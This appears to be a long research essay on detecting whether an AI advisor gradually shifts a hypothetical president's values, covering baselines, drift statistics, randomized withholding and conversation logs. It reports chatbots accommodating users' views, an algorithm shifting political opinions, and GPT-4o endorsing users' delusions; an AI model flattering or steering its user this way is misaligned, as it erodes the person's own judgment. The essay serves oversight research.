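A psychologist who compares every test with the original record flags the change at the fourth follow-up, but one who uses a rolling baseline, replacing the record after each test, never sees an index near 1.96. Daily use of an advisor is more likely to move someone gradually than all at once, so a rolling baseline would miss the kind of drift that matters most here.

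Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, discusses a similar choice for AI advisors that would keep a model of their user's values. The advisor could keep to the user's original values or update the model whenever the user reports a change. Lang thinks neither policy works in every case. Someone who says they no longer believe in vegetarianism may have changed their mind, or may be making excuses for having eaten meat. Lang would have the advisor and the user reason about the change together, with a heavier burden of proof on changes that are abrupt, large and poorly explained. This seems right for a sudden conversion, but each of Lund's five steps is small and probably comes with a decent explanation, so the burden of proof should depend on the total change since the original record.

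The drawback of a fixed baseline is that almost any leader's answers will eventually differ from it, because people's values shift over the years even without an AI advisor. The psychologist should therefore keep every wave of answers, not just the first. Comparing each wave with the one before it is a poor way to detect slow drift but a good way to date a sudden change, such as one that began soon after the developer replaced the advisor's underlying model.

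Factory engineers use cumulative-sum charts to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. According to course notes from Auburn University, the charts are mainly a tool for detecting gradual shifts. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains that the engineer adds up each new measurement's difference from a fixed target, scaled by the normal variation of the process. Random errors tend to cancel out in the sum, while a persistent shift builds up.

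The method could detect the fall of 0.8 that the index missed, provided that the fall lasts. The typical error in one of Lund's scores is about 0.39, so each new score would be about 2.1 typical errors below the target. With common settings, the psychologist subtracts an allowance of 0.5 from each such figure, adds up the results and raises an alarm when the total passes 4. The total would be about 1.6 after the first follow-up, 3.1 after the second and 4.7 after the third. But any error in the target also adds to the total at each follow-up. If Lund's original score were 0.4 too high, there would be a false alarm by about the eighth follow-up, which is another reason to average several early sittings.

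### When the leader will not sit tests

Many leaders would refuse all of this. Researchers studying a leader without the leader's cooperation usually work from speeches, and the best-developed method is operational code analysis, which scores a leader's beliefs about how politics works and how to act in it. *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 1999) applied it to the speeches of George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton. A coder, now usually a computer program, classes each verb by whether the speaker attributes the action to their own side or to others, and by whether the action is hostile (punishing, threatening, opposing) or friendly (supporting, promising, rewarding). The balance of verbs about others gives a score from −1 to +1 for how friendly the speaker believes the political world to be. The verbs about the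 speaker's own side show how cooperatively the speaker intends to act.

Renshon (2008), in *Stability and Change in Belief Systems*, used the method to follow George W. Bush through four periods. Yamashiro (2017), in *Religious Influences on Crisis Presidential Decision-Making*, reproduces the scores. Bush's score for the friendliness of the political world was 0.37 before he took office, 0.51 in his first months as president, 0.21 in the six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 0.29 in the first half of 2007. According to Yamashiro, some of Bush's beliefs changed significantly when he took office and again after the attacks, but none changed significantly between the last two periods. The first two scores are averages from only four and six speeches.

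Renshon's study is the closest existing work to a baseline for a serving president, and a major advantage is that it did not require interviewing him. Renshon measured each speech separately instead of pooling them, which made it possible to test whether a difference between two periods was larger than the ordinary variation between speeches. The results also show how much a president's scores can change with no AI involved, so a similar drop in Lund's scores would not by itself show that her advisor caused it.

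But operational codes mostly measure beliefs and tactics, so a president who describes a more hostile world after a terrorist attack may care about liberty as much as before. To isolate the influence of religion, Yamashiro removed the religious references from Bush's speeches and scored them again. The friendliness score changed by no more than 0.01 in any period. The differences across all the scores were largest in the period after the attacks, but none of them was statistically significant in that period. This suggests that an analyst who looked only at these scores would hardly notice if a president stopped mentioning God altogether.

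Language models can analyze more of a speech than its verbs. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026) reports that they estimate policy positions about as well as experts do, that different models arrive at the same estimates, and that the method works in virtually any language. This matters outside the English-speaking world because the older automated coding schemes could parse only English, according to *Forum*, a set of reports on new schemes for other languages. But a leader's policy positions don't show how much weight she gives each value. An analyst interested in Lund's values would do better to have a model collect every passage in which she sets liberty against order and record which she favors and why. The model should not be the one that advises her, since a slant in it could affect both her speeches and their analysis.

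All of this assumes that the words are hers. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) notes that the presidential speeches it analyses were certainly written by ghostwriters. A former speechwriter for Ronald Reagan told The Dartmouth (2017) that he and his colleagues pored over Reagan's earlier speeches, most of which Reagan had written himself before taking office. If Lund's staff do the same, they may keep writing speeches that defend liberty long after she has lost interest in it.

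An AI that drafts in a leader's style could also hide a change in her values. *ChatGPT for President!* (2025) found that when GPT imitated politicians such as Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, the phrases it generated reflected each politician's ideology. An AI that drafts in its own style could instead make her values appear to have changed when they haven't, by giving her speeches an emphasis she has never adopted.

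Unscripted remarks are the best remedy available. Schafer and Crichlow (2000), in *Bill Clinton's operational code*, compared Clinton's prepared speeches with his spontaneous comments and concluded that the comments better reflected his personal dispositions. For Lund, an analyst would give most weight to press conferences, debates and long interviews. If her answers there moved towards order while her speeches stayed the same, the most likely explanation would be that she had changed and her speechwriters had not. But even spontaneous answers may repeat a briefing note that an AI wrote that morning. Recordings of private discussions would be better evidence, but few presidents have left White House tapes as Kennedy and Johnson did.

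### How the record can mislead

The simplest mistake is to record the baseline too late. If Lund has already used the advisor for six months when the psychologist arrives, the baseline will include any drift from those months, and later comparisons will miss it. A newly elected leader may also have been using chatbots for years. Old speeches and interviews are therefore useful even if she agrees to every test, because their dates are certain and an analyst can score them at any time. A late baseline can still reveal further drift, but analysts should not present it as a record of what she valued before she used AI.

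A leader may also choose answers that make her look good. Franklin and colleagues warn that people do not always report their preferences honestly. A short version of Schwartz's questionnaire, reproduced in *Beyond stone and timber*, describes a person who thinks it important to be in charge and to have others do as they are told. A president who fears a leak will not mark that description as very like her. Forced choices between two respectable goals make it harder to look good, and keeping the answers secret reduces the incentive to try. If Lund exaggerates her love of liberty by the same amount in both tests, the difference between her scores is still correct. That difference may be wrong if her reasons for pretending change, for example because the first test came before an election and the second after it.

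Sometimes the respondent is honest but the words now mean something different to her. Researchers who study patients' quality of life call this response shift. A patient whose illness has got worse may rate their health the same as before because they now compare themselves with sicker people. Lund might rate security as very important both times, but mean safe streets the first time and, after two years of intelligence briefings, state secrets the second. Her score would be the same although her values had changed. Or she might lower liberty from 6 to 5 only because she now gives fewer sixes. Her advisor could contribute to this without persuading her of anything, by using "liberty" in a slightly different sense every day.

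Methods for correcting response shift need care, because medical researchers also count a change in the patient's priorities as a form of it. They remove that change to see what a treatment did, but a psychologist who did the same here would remove the drift the test is meant to find. A common check, asking people to rate their earlier state again by their present standards, relies on the faulty memory that made a written record necessary. Questions that leave little room for reinterpretation are safer. "Fourteen days in a cell without charge" will mean much the same to Lund in two years, and she can write down at the start what she takes vaguer words to mean.

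A leader may not have settled values on some subjects. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. They also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. If Lund has never thought about whether a machine should be allowed to decide to fire on a person, her first interview may partly create the value it records.

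The psychologist can find out which values are settled by asking about each one on several days, with the wording reversed, before the advisor arrives. If Lund accepts the bill at 55, 60 and 65 lives, a later shift could indicate drift. If she accepts it at 20, 60 and 150, the record should describe her view as unsettled, and a later answer of 30 is no evidence of drift. The psychologist should still follow up on unsettled subjects. Strandberg and colleagues' participants were easiest to fool where they were unsure, so an advisor may have the most influence on these subjects, even though the baseline is least able to reveal it.

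Repeating questions word for word keeps differences in phrasing from being mistaken for changes in values, but a politician who remembers her last answer may repeat it to be consistent. The psychologist can mix the repeated questions with new ones that other people have already answered in the same way as the old. If Lund gives the same answers as before to the old questions but answers the new ones differently, she is probably remembering what she said.

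### Keeping the file from the advisor

An advisor with access to the baseline could spoil it without intending to deceive anyone. Lund might ask for help preparing for the follow-up interview, and the advisor would remind her what she said last time. Her answers would then match even if her values had changed. The developer could also train the advisor to be careful on the subjects the test covers. Someone who wanted to influence Lund would find the baseline useful too, since it lists her reasons and the point at which she gives way.

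This is a drawback of the personalized advisors that Lang has in mind. They would build a model of the user's values from questionnaires, interviews and perhaps records of behaviour, and use it to remind the user of commitments they might be neglecting. Lund could benefit from such reminders, but the model could not also serve as her baseline, because the system under suspicion would be keeping and revising the evidence. She would need a separate record that the advisor never reads, and she should not discuss the record's questions with the advisor.

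No established practice exists for keeping such a record, so the choice of custodian has to depend on who could misuse it. Lund should not hold the only copy, because if her values drift she might change the record to match them and sincerely believe she was correcting it. Her chief of staff depends on her for a job. The company that runs the advisor has an interest in whether drift is found, and her intelligence service would gain leverage over her. A foreign government would pay a great deal to know how many deaths she would accept before giving way in a hostage crisis.

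The best custodian is probably someone who owes Lund confidentiality but whom she cannot easily dismiss, such as a retired judge or a senior national archivist. In a company, it could be a lawyer who answers to the independent directors. Lund would choose the custodian before she began using the advisor, and the custodian should not rely on the same system. The interviewer would seal the record on the day of the interview, and the custodian would store it offline. They could also deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, with a second institution. If anyone altered a word of the record, its hash would no longer match the deposited one.

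After each follow-up, the custodian would tell Lund and the people she had named at the start which trade-offs had changed by more than chance would explain, and roughly when. The questions would stay sealed for the next sitting. Lund should also agree at the outset on a timetable for the comparisons, or name someone else who can order them, because a president whose values had drifted would see little reason to ask for one herself.

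## Estimating what the leader would have chosen without the advisor

Comparing President Lund with her original record can show that her values have changed, but they might have changed just as much without an AI advisor. To identify the advisor's effect, an analyst has to estimate what she would have chosen, or come to value, without it. This is fairly easy for a single decision, because she can write down her own answer before she sees any advice. It is much harder for two years of gradual change, which methods suited to single decisions can miss altogether.

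### The pull of one piece of advice

Suppose Lund has 100 million to divide between the police and legal aid. Before she consults the advisor, she writes down that she would give the police 40 million. The advisor recommends 70 million, and she settles on 55. Psychologists measure this kind of influence with the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)

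Lund moved 15 of a possible 30 million, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had fully adopted it. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it, but *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an estimate that this happens in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

The measure comes from judge–advisor experiments, in which a person estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, sees someone else's estimate and may then revise their own. Most people stay closer to their first answer. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, an early review put the typical weight given to advice at 0.2 to 0.3, and a later meta-analysis found an average of 0.39. People who knew nothing about the advisor's quality gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain questions (about 0.55) than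 on questions with a definite answer (about 0.35). Lund's budget question is subjective. But most of these experiments predate chatbots, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research suggesting that people may rely less on algorithms for subjective tasks. It also cites research in which inconsistent AI advice still swayed moral judgments.

The label on the advice seems to matter little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) plots data from an earlier experiment in which people changed their beliefs about as much when advice was labelled "AI" as when it was labelled "human". In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people on a university course play a city manager who forecasts quantities such as the number of grant applications. The average weight they gave the advice was 0.38 when it was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system,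 0.41 from a personal AI assistant and 0.44 from a human expert.

When Liu and Sinchaisri instead fitted a single weight to all the rounds with a given advisor, they got 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. This method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the person's first forecast. The same people therefore seem to move either less than halfway or more than halfway toward the advice, depending on the formula. An analyst who wants to follow Lund's weight over time should choose the formula before seeing any data. The analyst should also set a rule in advance for small gaps between Lund's starting figure and the advice, because if Lund starts at 40, the advisor says 42 and Lund ends at 45 for some unrelated reason, the weight is 2.5.

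Lund should also note how sure she is of her first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found, with only 27 participants, that people were less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they had been more confident in their own. If the average weight Lund gives the advisor's answers rises in her second year, she may trust the advisor more, or she may be less sure of her own answers because the subjects are less familiar.

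The weight doesn't capture every kind of influence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice reduced the share of questions on which people suspended judgment by about 16 percentage points. People also became more confident, although they answered fewer questions correctly. If Lund would have put off a decision and the advisor's fluent answer leads her to make it today, the advisor has influenced her, but there is no first number to put in the formula. Her notes should therefore allow "I don't know yet" as an answer. The formula also fails when the advice matches her first judgment, because it then divides by zero. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, so she could take in new reasons without changing her number.

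The formula also treats the advice as fixed, but a chatbot may change its advice to suit the person it is talking to. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The sums ChatGPT suggested for the charity averaged £36.70, close to the human advisors' average of £35.90. But when the researchers put the question to the same model without a prior conversation, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. They conclude that the model had accommodated the people it was talking to.

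Lund's weight of advice depends on which of the advisor's recommendations it is measured against. Her advisor might recommend 90 million for the police on its own, but 60 million after hearing that she favours 40 million. If she then settles on 50 million, the weight is 0.5 measured against what the advisor told her and 0.2 measured against its independent view. The analyst could record both by first putting the question to a fresh copy of the advisor, with no memory of Lund, and sealing the reply. The difference between the two recommendations would show how far the advisor shifts its advice towards her view.

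### Withholding the advisor at random

A busy president won't write down a first judgment every time, and doing so might make her more reluctant to change it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate reliance without recorded first judgments. For each case, the researchers measured what share of people who had received no advice disagreed with the AI, and how far the average decision of advised people had moved towards the AI's answer. If 60 percent of unadvised people disagree with the AI but only 45 percent of advised people do, the advice has closed 15 of a possible 60 points, or a quarter of the gap.

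Lund has no control group, but she can act as her own comparison if someone withholds the advisor from some of her decisions. Doctors do something similar in N-of-1 trials, which test a treatment on a single patient. *Exploring human biology with N-of-1 clinical trials* explains that they take measurements both on and off the treatment, and can randomize the order. In Lund's case, an official would collect decisions of a similar kind, such as clemency petitions or surveillance warrants, and toss a coin for each one to determine whether she may consult the advisor. A rater who doesn't know the result of the toss would then score every decision from 1 (strongly favours liberty) to 10 (strongly favours order). The coin toss prevents Lund from saving the advisor for the hard cases, which might come out differently even without it.

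The number of decisions limits what such a trial can find. With *n* decisions in each arm, the smallest difference that the trial would detect 80 percent of the time, using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations

With 20 decisions in each arm, the smallest shift the trial could reliably detect is about 0.9 standard deviations. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the advisor would have to move Lund's decisions by almost 2 points on the ten-point scale. Detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 decisions in each arm. A president may well decide 350 clemency petitions but won't face that many comparable questions about war.

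Recording Lund's first judgments would help, if she agreed to it. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the amount people initially said they would donate accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the amount they finally donated. If Lund's first judgments predicted her decisions equally well, the analyst could subtract that variation, and the smallest detectable difference with 20 decisions per arm would fall from 0.9 to about 0.5.

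Decisions made close together also tend to be similar. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* warns that a trend over time, or a cycle unrelated to the treatment, can lead to wrong conclusions about a single patient. An analyst learns less from ten warrants that Lund signs in the week after a bombing than from ten spread over a year. Tossing the coin within small groups of consecutive decisions, so that each week has some of both kinds, reduces this problem.

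Lund's human advisors can distort the result too. Liu and Sinchaisri modelled an advisor who expects the decision-maker to also consult a personal AI, and found that the advisor does best by leaning the opposite way from the AI. Suppose the justice minister overstates the case for liberty because she expects the AI to argue for order. If the official has withheld the AI and the minister doesn't know, Lund hears only the overstated case. Lund's decisions without the AI will then lean further towards liberty than they would in a government that had no AI, and the trial will exaggerate the AI's effect.

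Maier and colleagues effectively ran a withholding trial across people. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of the differences were statistically significant. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly £8 or more, so it could have missed a smaller effect. It also tested only a single short conversation, which left little time for any effect to accumulate.

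### Why lasting drift cancels out

A president who has used an advisor for two years is in a different position. Say that when Lund took office she would have accepted detention without charge if it saved 60 lives. Now, deciding alone, she would accept it for 40, and after a conversation with the advisor she would accept it for 35. A withholding trial compares 35 with 40 and finds a difference of 5. It completely misses the fall from 60 to 40, because Lund brings her changed values to both kinds of decision:

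- with the advisor: original values + accumulated drift + present reliance
- without the advisor: original values + accumulated drift
- difference: present reliance

Adding more decisions only makes the estimate of present reliance more precise. A result near zero can even be a bad sign, because if Lund has completely adopted the advisor's priorities, she will give the same answers with and without it, just as a president it never influenced would.

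The weight of advice has the same flaw. Lund's first answer to the budget question might rise from 40 to 65 by her second year. If the advisor still recommends 70 and she settles on 67.5, the weight is 0.5, as before. Her first answers, in date order, are therefore more informative than the weights. If they keep moving towards what the advisor usually recommends, the analyst has a reason to look for drift. They could also move because she has learned new facts, so the analyst should check them against the fixed-fact trade-offs in her baseline.

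Experiments have found *carryover*, meaning influence from earlier advice that persists in decisions made without the advisor. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), by Vicente and Matute, people did a simulated medical task with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. When they later did the task alone, they made the same mistakes. In their follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people judged 60 tissue samples with the AI and then 25 without it. Warnings weakened the carryover, but in one experiment people who had used the AI with a warning still made more errors than people who had worked without AI throughout. The follow-up also cites a case study of clinicians whose decisions changed unintentionally after they had repeatedly seen an AI model's predictions.

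These tasks had right answers, so they show that people can absorb an AI's way of judging, but not that they absorb its values. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examined how a different kind of AI system affects political opinions. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to either the feed chosen by its algorithm or a chronological feed, and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. Some people had to switch and others kept the feed they already used, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off separately.

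Switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25.2 percent of people who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterward.

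A researcher who had only tested switching the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no political effect. Lund's advisor could similarly make lasting changes to her surroundings. It may have introduced her to certain think tanks or suggested the economist she later hired, and she would still have those contacts and that economist on a day when she couldn't consult it.

The two groups in the X experiment were switched in opposite directions, but they had also chosen different feeds beforehand. Only about a quarter of participants had turned down the default for the chronological feed. They may have been easier to influence than the rest, in which case turning the algorithm off for the rest had no effect partly because it had changed their views little. The algorithm also changed opinions on current issues but not which party people identified with. *Algorithm on X effects political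 views in the USA*, the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. Values may be similarly slow to change, so the asymmetry is more a reason for caution about the method than a measurement of value drift.

### How long an advisor-free period must last

The *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting guideline for medical trials in which each patient receives two treatments in turn, recommends leaving a gap between treatments, called a washout, that is long enough for the first to wear off. If the gap is too short, the first treatment affects the measurements of the second. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* notes that this carryover makes researchers more likely to miss a real difference. That paper advises estimating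 the length of the carryover from pilot data or earlier studies before designing the trial.

Researchers can look up how fast the body removes a drug, but no such figure exists for how fast an advisor's influence on a president fades. The moral judgments in Teng and colleagues' experiment had not moved back after two weeks, and seven weeks without X's algorithm made no detectable difference to people's politics. A weekend without the advisor, or one decision made without it in a normal week, is therefore far too little to restore Lund's earlier values.

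If the influence fades at a steady rate with a half-life of two months, an eighth of it would remain after six months. With a half-life of a year, about 70 percent would remain. If Lund has come to hold the new values as firmly as she held the old ones, they may not fade at all, and no washout would be long enough. *Persistent carry over in a two period randomised crossover design* discusses trials in which researchers expect, and even want, a lasting effect, such as trials of programmes meant to build healthy habits. Participants in such trials do not return to their starting point when the programme stops.

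An advisor-free period can still help the analyst separate temporary influence from lasting change. Lund would answer the trade-off questions just before the break and every month during it. If she accepts detention at 35 lives before the break, and her answer rises to 40 and stays there, then 5 lives of the change depended on regular contact with the advisor. The remaining gap between 40 and her original 60 is lasting, although the break cannot show what caused it. The analyst should end the break when her answers have levelled off, not on a date fixed in advance. This could take most of a year if the influence fades slowly, and few presidents would go that long without a tool they rely on. If her staff kept using the same system to write her briefings, she would still be exposed to its influence.

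The X experiment suggests that it is better to randomize before anyone has started using the advisor. A government that plans to give an advisor to 40 ministers and senior officials could record everyone's values, give it to a randomly chosen 20 straight away and make the other 20 wait a year. Any drift the advisor caused during that year would appear in only one group, so it would not cancel out when the groups were compared. Ministers talk to each other, which would blur the comparison, and the result would describe ministers in general rather than Lund. But it would give some idea of how much drift to expect, and the comparison can't be run once everyone has the advisor.

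### Estimating a path that never happened

Nobody can go back and randomize Lund's first two years, so the alternative is to model how her values would have changed without the advisor. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops such a method for recommenders, the software that decides which posts or videos to show people. The method is meant to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it.

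The method starts from records of what past users saw and what they picked. A neural network takes a user's history and estimates their current preferences. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume that people usually pick what they like most but sometimes pick something else. This rule turns the estimated preferences into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people picked. To simulate a new recommender, the researchers let it choose the next set of items, use the network to predict the user's pick, add that pick to the history and repeat. Many runs of this simulation produce a range of paths that the user's preferences might take under a recommender nobody has used.

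To approximate life without a recommender, Carroll and colleagues simulate one that shows items at random. They call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. They then take the items that the user chose under the real recommender and score them twice, first by the preferences the user has now and then by the preferences the user would have had under the random one:

distance = sum over time of (value of each choice by actual preferences − value of the same choice by natural preferences)

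For Lund, this would mean listing the bills she signed and judging how good they are twice, first by her present values and then by the values she would have had without an advisor. An advantage of this measure is that it ignores changes in her values that wouldn't affect how she judges her own decisions.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained to keep users engaged over the long term scored 7.49 by the preferences it had produced and −1.09 by the users' natural ones. A more short-sighted recommender scored 5.71 and 2.01, so the long-term one did better only when judged by preferences it had already changed. When the researchers used the trained network in place of the true preferences, it still ranked a recommender trained to avoid such shifts above one that was not. But it estimated the long-term recommender's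 score by natural preferences as 2.05 instead of −1.09, so even in a simplified world the method made a harmful shift look much milder than it was.

The network learned from thousands of histories collected under several different recommenders, and there are not thousands of presidents with different advisors. An analyst could train it on ordinary users and assume that presidents change in the same way, but the estimate would then depend mostly on that assumption. The analyst also needs to know what the president wants in the long run. Carroll and colleagues point out that their "preferences" are what drives a user's choices at the moment, which may not capture what the person wants in the long run.

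Kanwal and Tran propose a more general measure of the gap between the two paths:

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] )

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time *t*, π is the AI system's behavior, and π₀ is a reference policy that the system is compared with. E is the average over the ways events could turn out, and *d* is a measure of distance. The proposal would limit both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

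In the earlier example, Lund's liberty score fell by 0.3 at each of five follow-ups. If it would have fallen by 0.1 each time without the advisor, the gap grows from 0.2 to 1.0, and the sum is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 3.0. The sum reflects both how far her values have moved and how long she has governed with altered values. Kanwal and Tran describe their limit on each Δ(t) as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the total gap by time *t*. A limit on speed would apply to the gap's growth between follow-ups, which here is always 0.2.

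Taking averages before measuring the distance also hides the effect of flattery. If Lund could have gone either way in her first months, and a flattering advisor strengthens whichever inclination she has, she might end up one point more liberal in half of the possible histories and one point more authoritarian in the other half. The average is zero, the same as without the advisor, so the formula gives a gap of zero even though the advisor moved her a full point in every history. Comparing the whole spread of outcomes would show the difference.

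The answer also depends heavily on the reference policy. Kanwal and Tran suggest using minimal intervention as the reference in some settings and a human tutor in education. Without the advisor, Lund would still have needed people to structure her thoughts and summarize her papers, and they would have influenced her too. If human aides doing this work would have lowered her liberty score by 1.2 over the period, the gap is only 0.3, compared with 1.0 when the reference is no advisor at all. A citizen who wants to know whether the advisor changed the president needs the comparison with no advisor, while a government deciding whether to replace the advisor with more staff needs the comparison with human aides. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open the reference policy, the distance measure and the size of the limits, so their formula defines what an analyst should estimate but not how to estimate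 it.

### What would have changed anyway

These calculations all depend on the figure of 0.1 for Lund's *natural change*, the change in her values that would have happened without the advisor. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people reorganize what they care about as their roles change and as they see less time ahead of them. Becoming president is a very large change of role, and events can change a president further, as George W. Bush's scores after September 2001 showed.

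Lund's trend before she got the advisor gives one estimate of how she would have changed without it. If her score was falling by 0.1 every few months before she got the advisor and by 0.3 afterward, the faster fall needs an explanation. This method requires several measurements from before she got the advisor, and it assumes that the old trend would have continued. Taking office breaks that assumption, so the comparison is most convincing when she starts using the advisor well into her term.

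Another estimate uses comparison leaders, who hold similar jobs but do not use an AI advisor. The analyst subtracts their average change from Lund's. If her liberty score fell by 1.5 and the scores of four similar presidents fell by 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1, their average fall is 0.65, which leaves 0.85 that the advisor might explain. The subtraction removes influences shared by all five countries, such as a worldwide rise in terrorism.

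But Lund is only one leader, and if the advisor had no effect and the five presidents were otherwise interchangeable, she would have a one in five chance of showing the largest fall. To lower that chance to the usual 5 percent, the analyst would need 19 comparison leaders, all with comparable records of their values. There may not be 19 presidents in similar enough situations, but there could be enough mayors to test one mayor this way, or enough heads of large companies to test one of them.

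Unusual events are a bigger problem than having few leaders to compare. If a bomb goes off in Lund's capital and in no other president's, subtracting the other presidents' average doesn't remove its effect on Lund's choices. The analyst could compare Lund with leaders who have been through a similar attack, but the more closely the attacks have to match, the fewer leaders remain.

Leaders also choose whether to use AI. In one part of Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants had to type in a code to see the personal AI's advice. Over ten rounds, 20 of the 69 never did so and three did so every time, so people seem to differ a good deal in how readily they turn to an AI. A president who adopts an advisor early may be more open to change, or may be overwhelmed by a crisis that is already changing her priorities. Either way, her values would have changed more than the comparison leaders'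 even without the advisor. Matching leaders by age, party and time in office helps only if those traits account for this difference.

Comparing policy areas within Lund's own record avoids some of these difficulties. If she consults the advisor every day about security and never about farming, ageing, holding office and facing elections could have changed her values in both areas, but she has dealt with farming without the advisor's help. A large change on security and none on farming would suggest that the advisor had an influence. It would not prove it, because she probably consults the advisor about security because events keep forcing her to deal with it, and those events could also have changed her values.

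### A model of the earlier leader

An analyst could try to build a stand-in for the Lund of two years ago by giving an AI model her speeches, decisions and interviews from before she used the advisor, then asking how she would decide on today's bill. A simpler statistical model could estimate from her old votes how much weight she gave to liberty, cost and public opinion, and apply those weights to new bills.

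Either model predicts decisions, so it has the same limitation as an observer who sees only Lund's signature. If it predicts that the earlier Lund would have refused a bill she has now signed, the difference may come from something she learned rather than a change in her values. The analyst can reduce this problem by giving the model the same trade-off questions that Lund answers, with the facts held fixed, and by giving it the information she has learned since.

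The analyst should also measure how often the model is wrong about the earlier Lund by setting aside some of her old decisions, training the model on the rest and checking its predictions of the ones set aside. If it gets 16 of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. If it then agrees with only 11 of her 20 latest decisions, the drop is weak evidence that she has changed, because a gap at least this large between two sets of 20 would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time. A single surprising decision is even weaker evidence, since a model that is right 80 percent of the time disagrees with an unchanged president on about one bill in five.

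Accuracy on old decisions is also weak evidence of accuracy on new kinds of decision. Most of the bills Lund receives in her first years are about taxes, policing and schools, and the model may predict her decisions on these well. In her third year she might have to decide whether the army can use weapons that select their own targets, a subject she has never discussed. A statistical model would have no relevant data. An AI model would still answer fluently, based on what its training suggests a politician like her would say. Franklin and colleagues describe how recommender systems also assume that a user's preferences resemble those of people with a similar background. That may be adequate for suggesting films, but a leader's most important decisions are often the ones on which she differs from similar politicians.

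How the model fills such gaps matters most if it comes from the same company as the advisor. Say the advisor has a slight slant towards order and has gradually passed it on to Lund. A model of the earlier Lund built on the same underlying system would probably have the same slant on questions her old record doesn't cover. It would predict that the earlier Lund would have approved the weapons. Because the present Lund also approves them, the analyst would conclude that nothing has changed.

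Using models from several unrelated companies helps, because disagreement between them shows where the prediction comes from the model and not from Lund's record. But companies train their models on much the same text, so even unanimous predictions could share a bias. The models should also have no training data from after she began using the advisor. A newer model may have been trained on two years of her recent speeches, and would then predict what she would choose now instead of what she would have chosen without the advisor.

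The way the analyst asks the question could also bias the answer. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's positions moved towards those of the people it was advising, and a model playing the earlier Lund might shift in the same way if it were told why the present Lund had signed. The analyst should put every question in a fixed form, in a new session, without mentioning her current view. Lund should not ask the questions herself, because she might well persuade the model to agree with her if she argued with it for an hour.

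## What conversation logs can reveal

A conversation log is the best available record of what an AI advisor told President Lund. An auditor can use it to check whether the advisor consistently favored one side, and whether it did so before or after her views changed. Nobody has published such an audit for a head of government. The closest studies cover either huge numbers of single conversations with ordinary users, or the long chat histories of a few people who became deluded while using chatbots.

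### What a log must hold

Most people who save a conversation save only the text on the screen, which omits much of what determined the answers. In the table, "operator" means whoever sets up the model for Lund, such as her office's IT department.

| Item in the log | What an auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Lund's exact prompts, with times | Whether she or the advisor raised an idea first |
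| Full answers, including any she rejected and asked for again | What she read before she got an answer she liked |
| Model version | Whether a shift began when the developer replaced the model |
| The developer's and operator's instructions | Whether someone told the advisor to lean one way |
| Stored memory | What information about her views was shaping the answers |
| Sources retrieved | Whether a slant came from the model or from the documents it found |
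| Later edits | Which of the advisor's words and reasons she made her own |

An advisor's behaviour can be impossible to reproduce from logs that lack its instructions and memory. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used excerpts from the real conversations of 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written most of the chatbot replies. When the researchers had GPT-4o answer the same messages again, it scored 50.3 percent for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, compared with 86.2 percent for the original replies.

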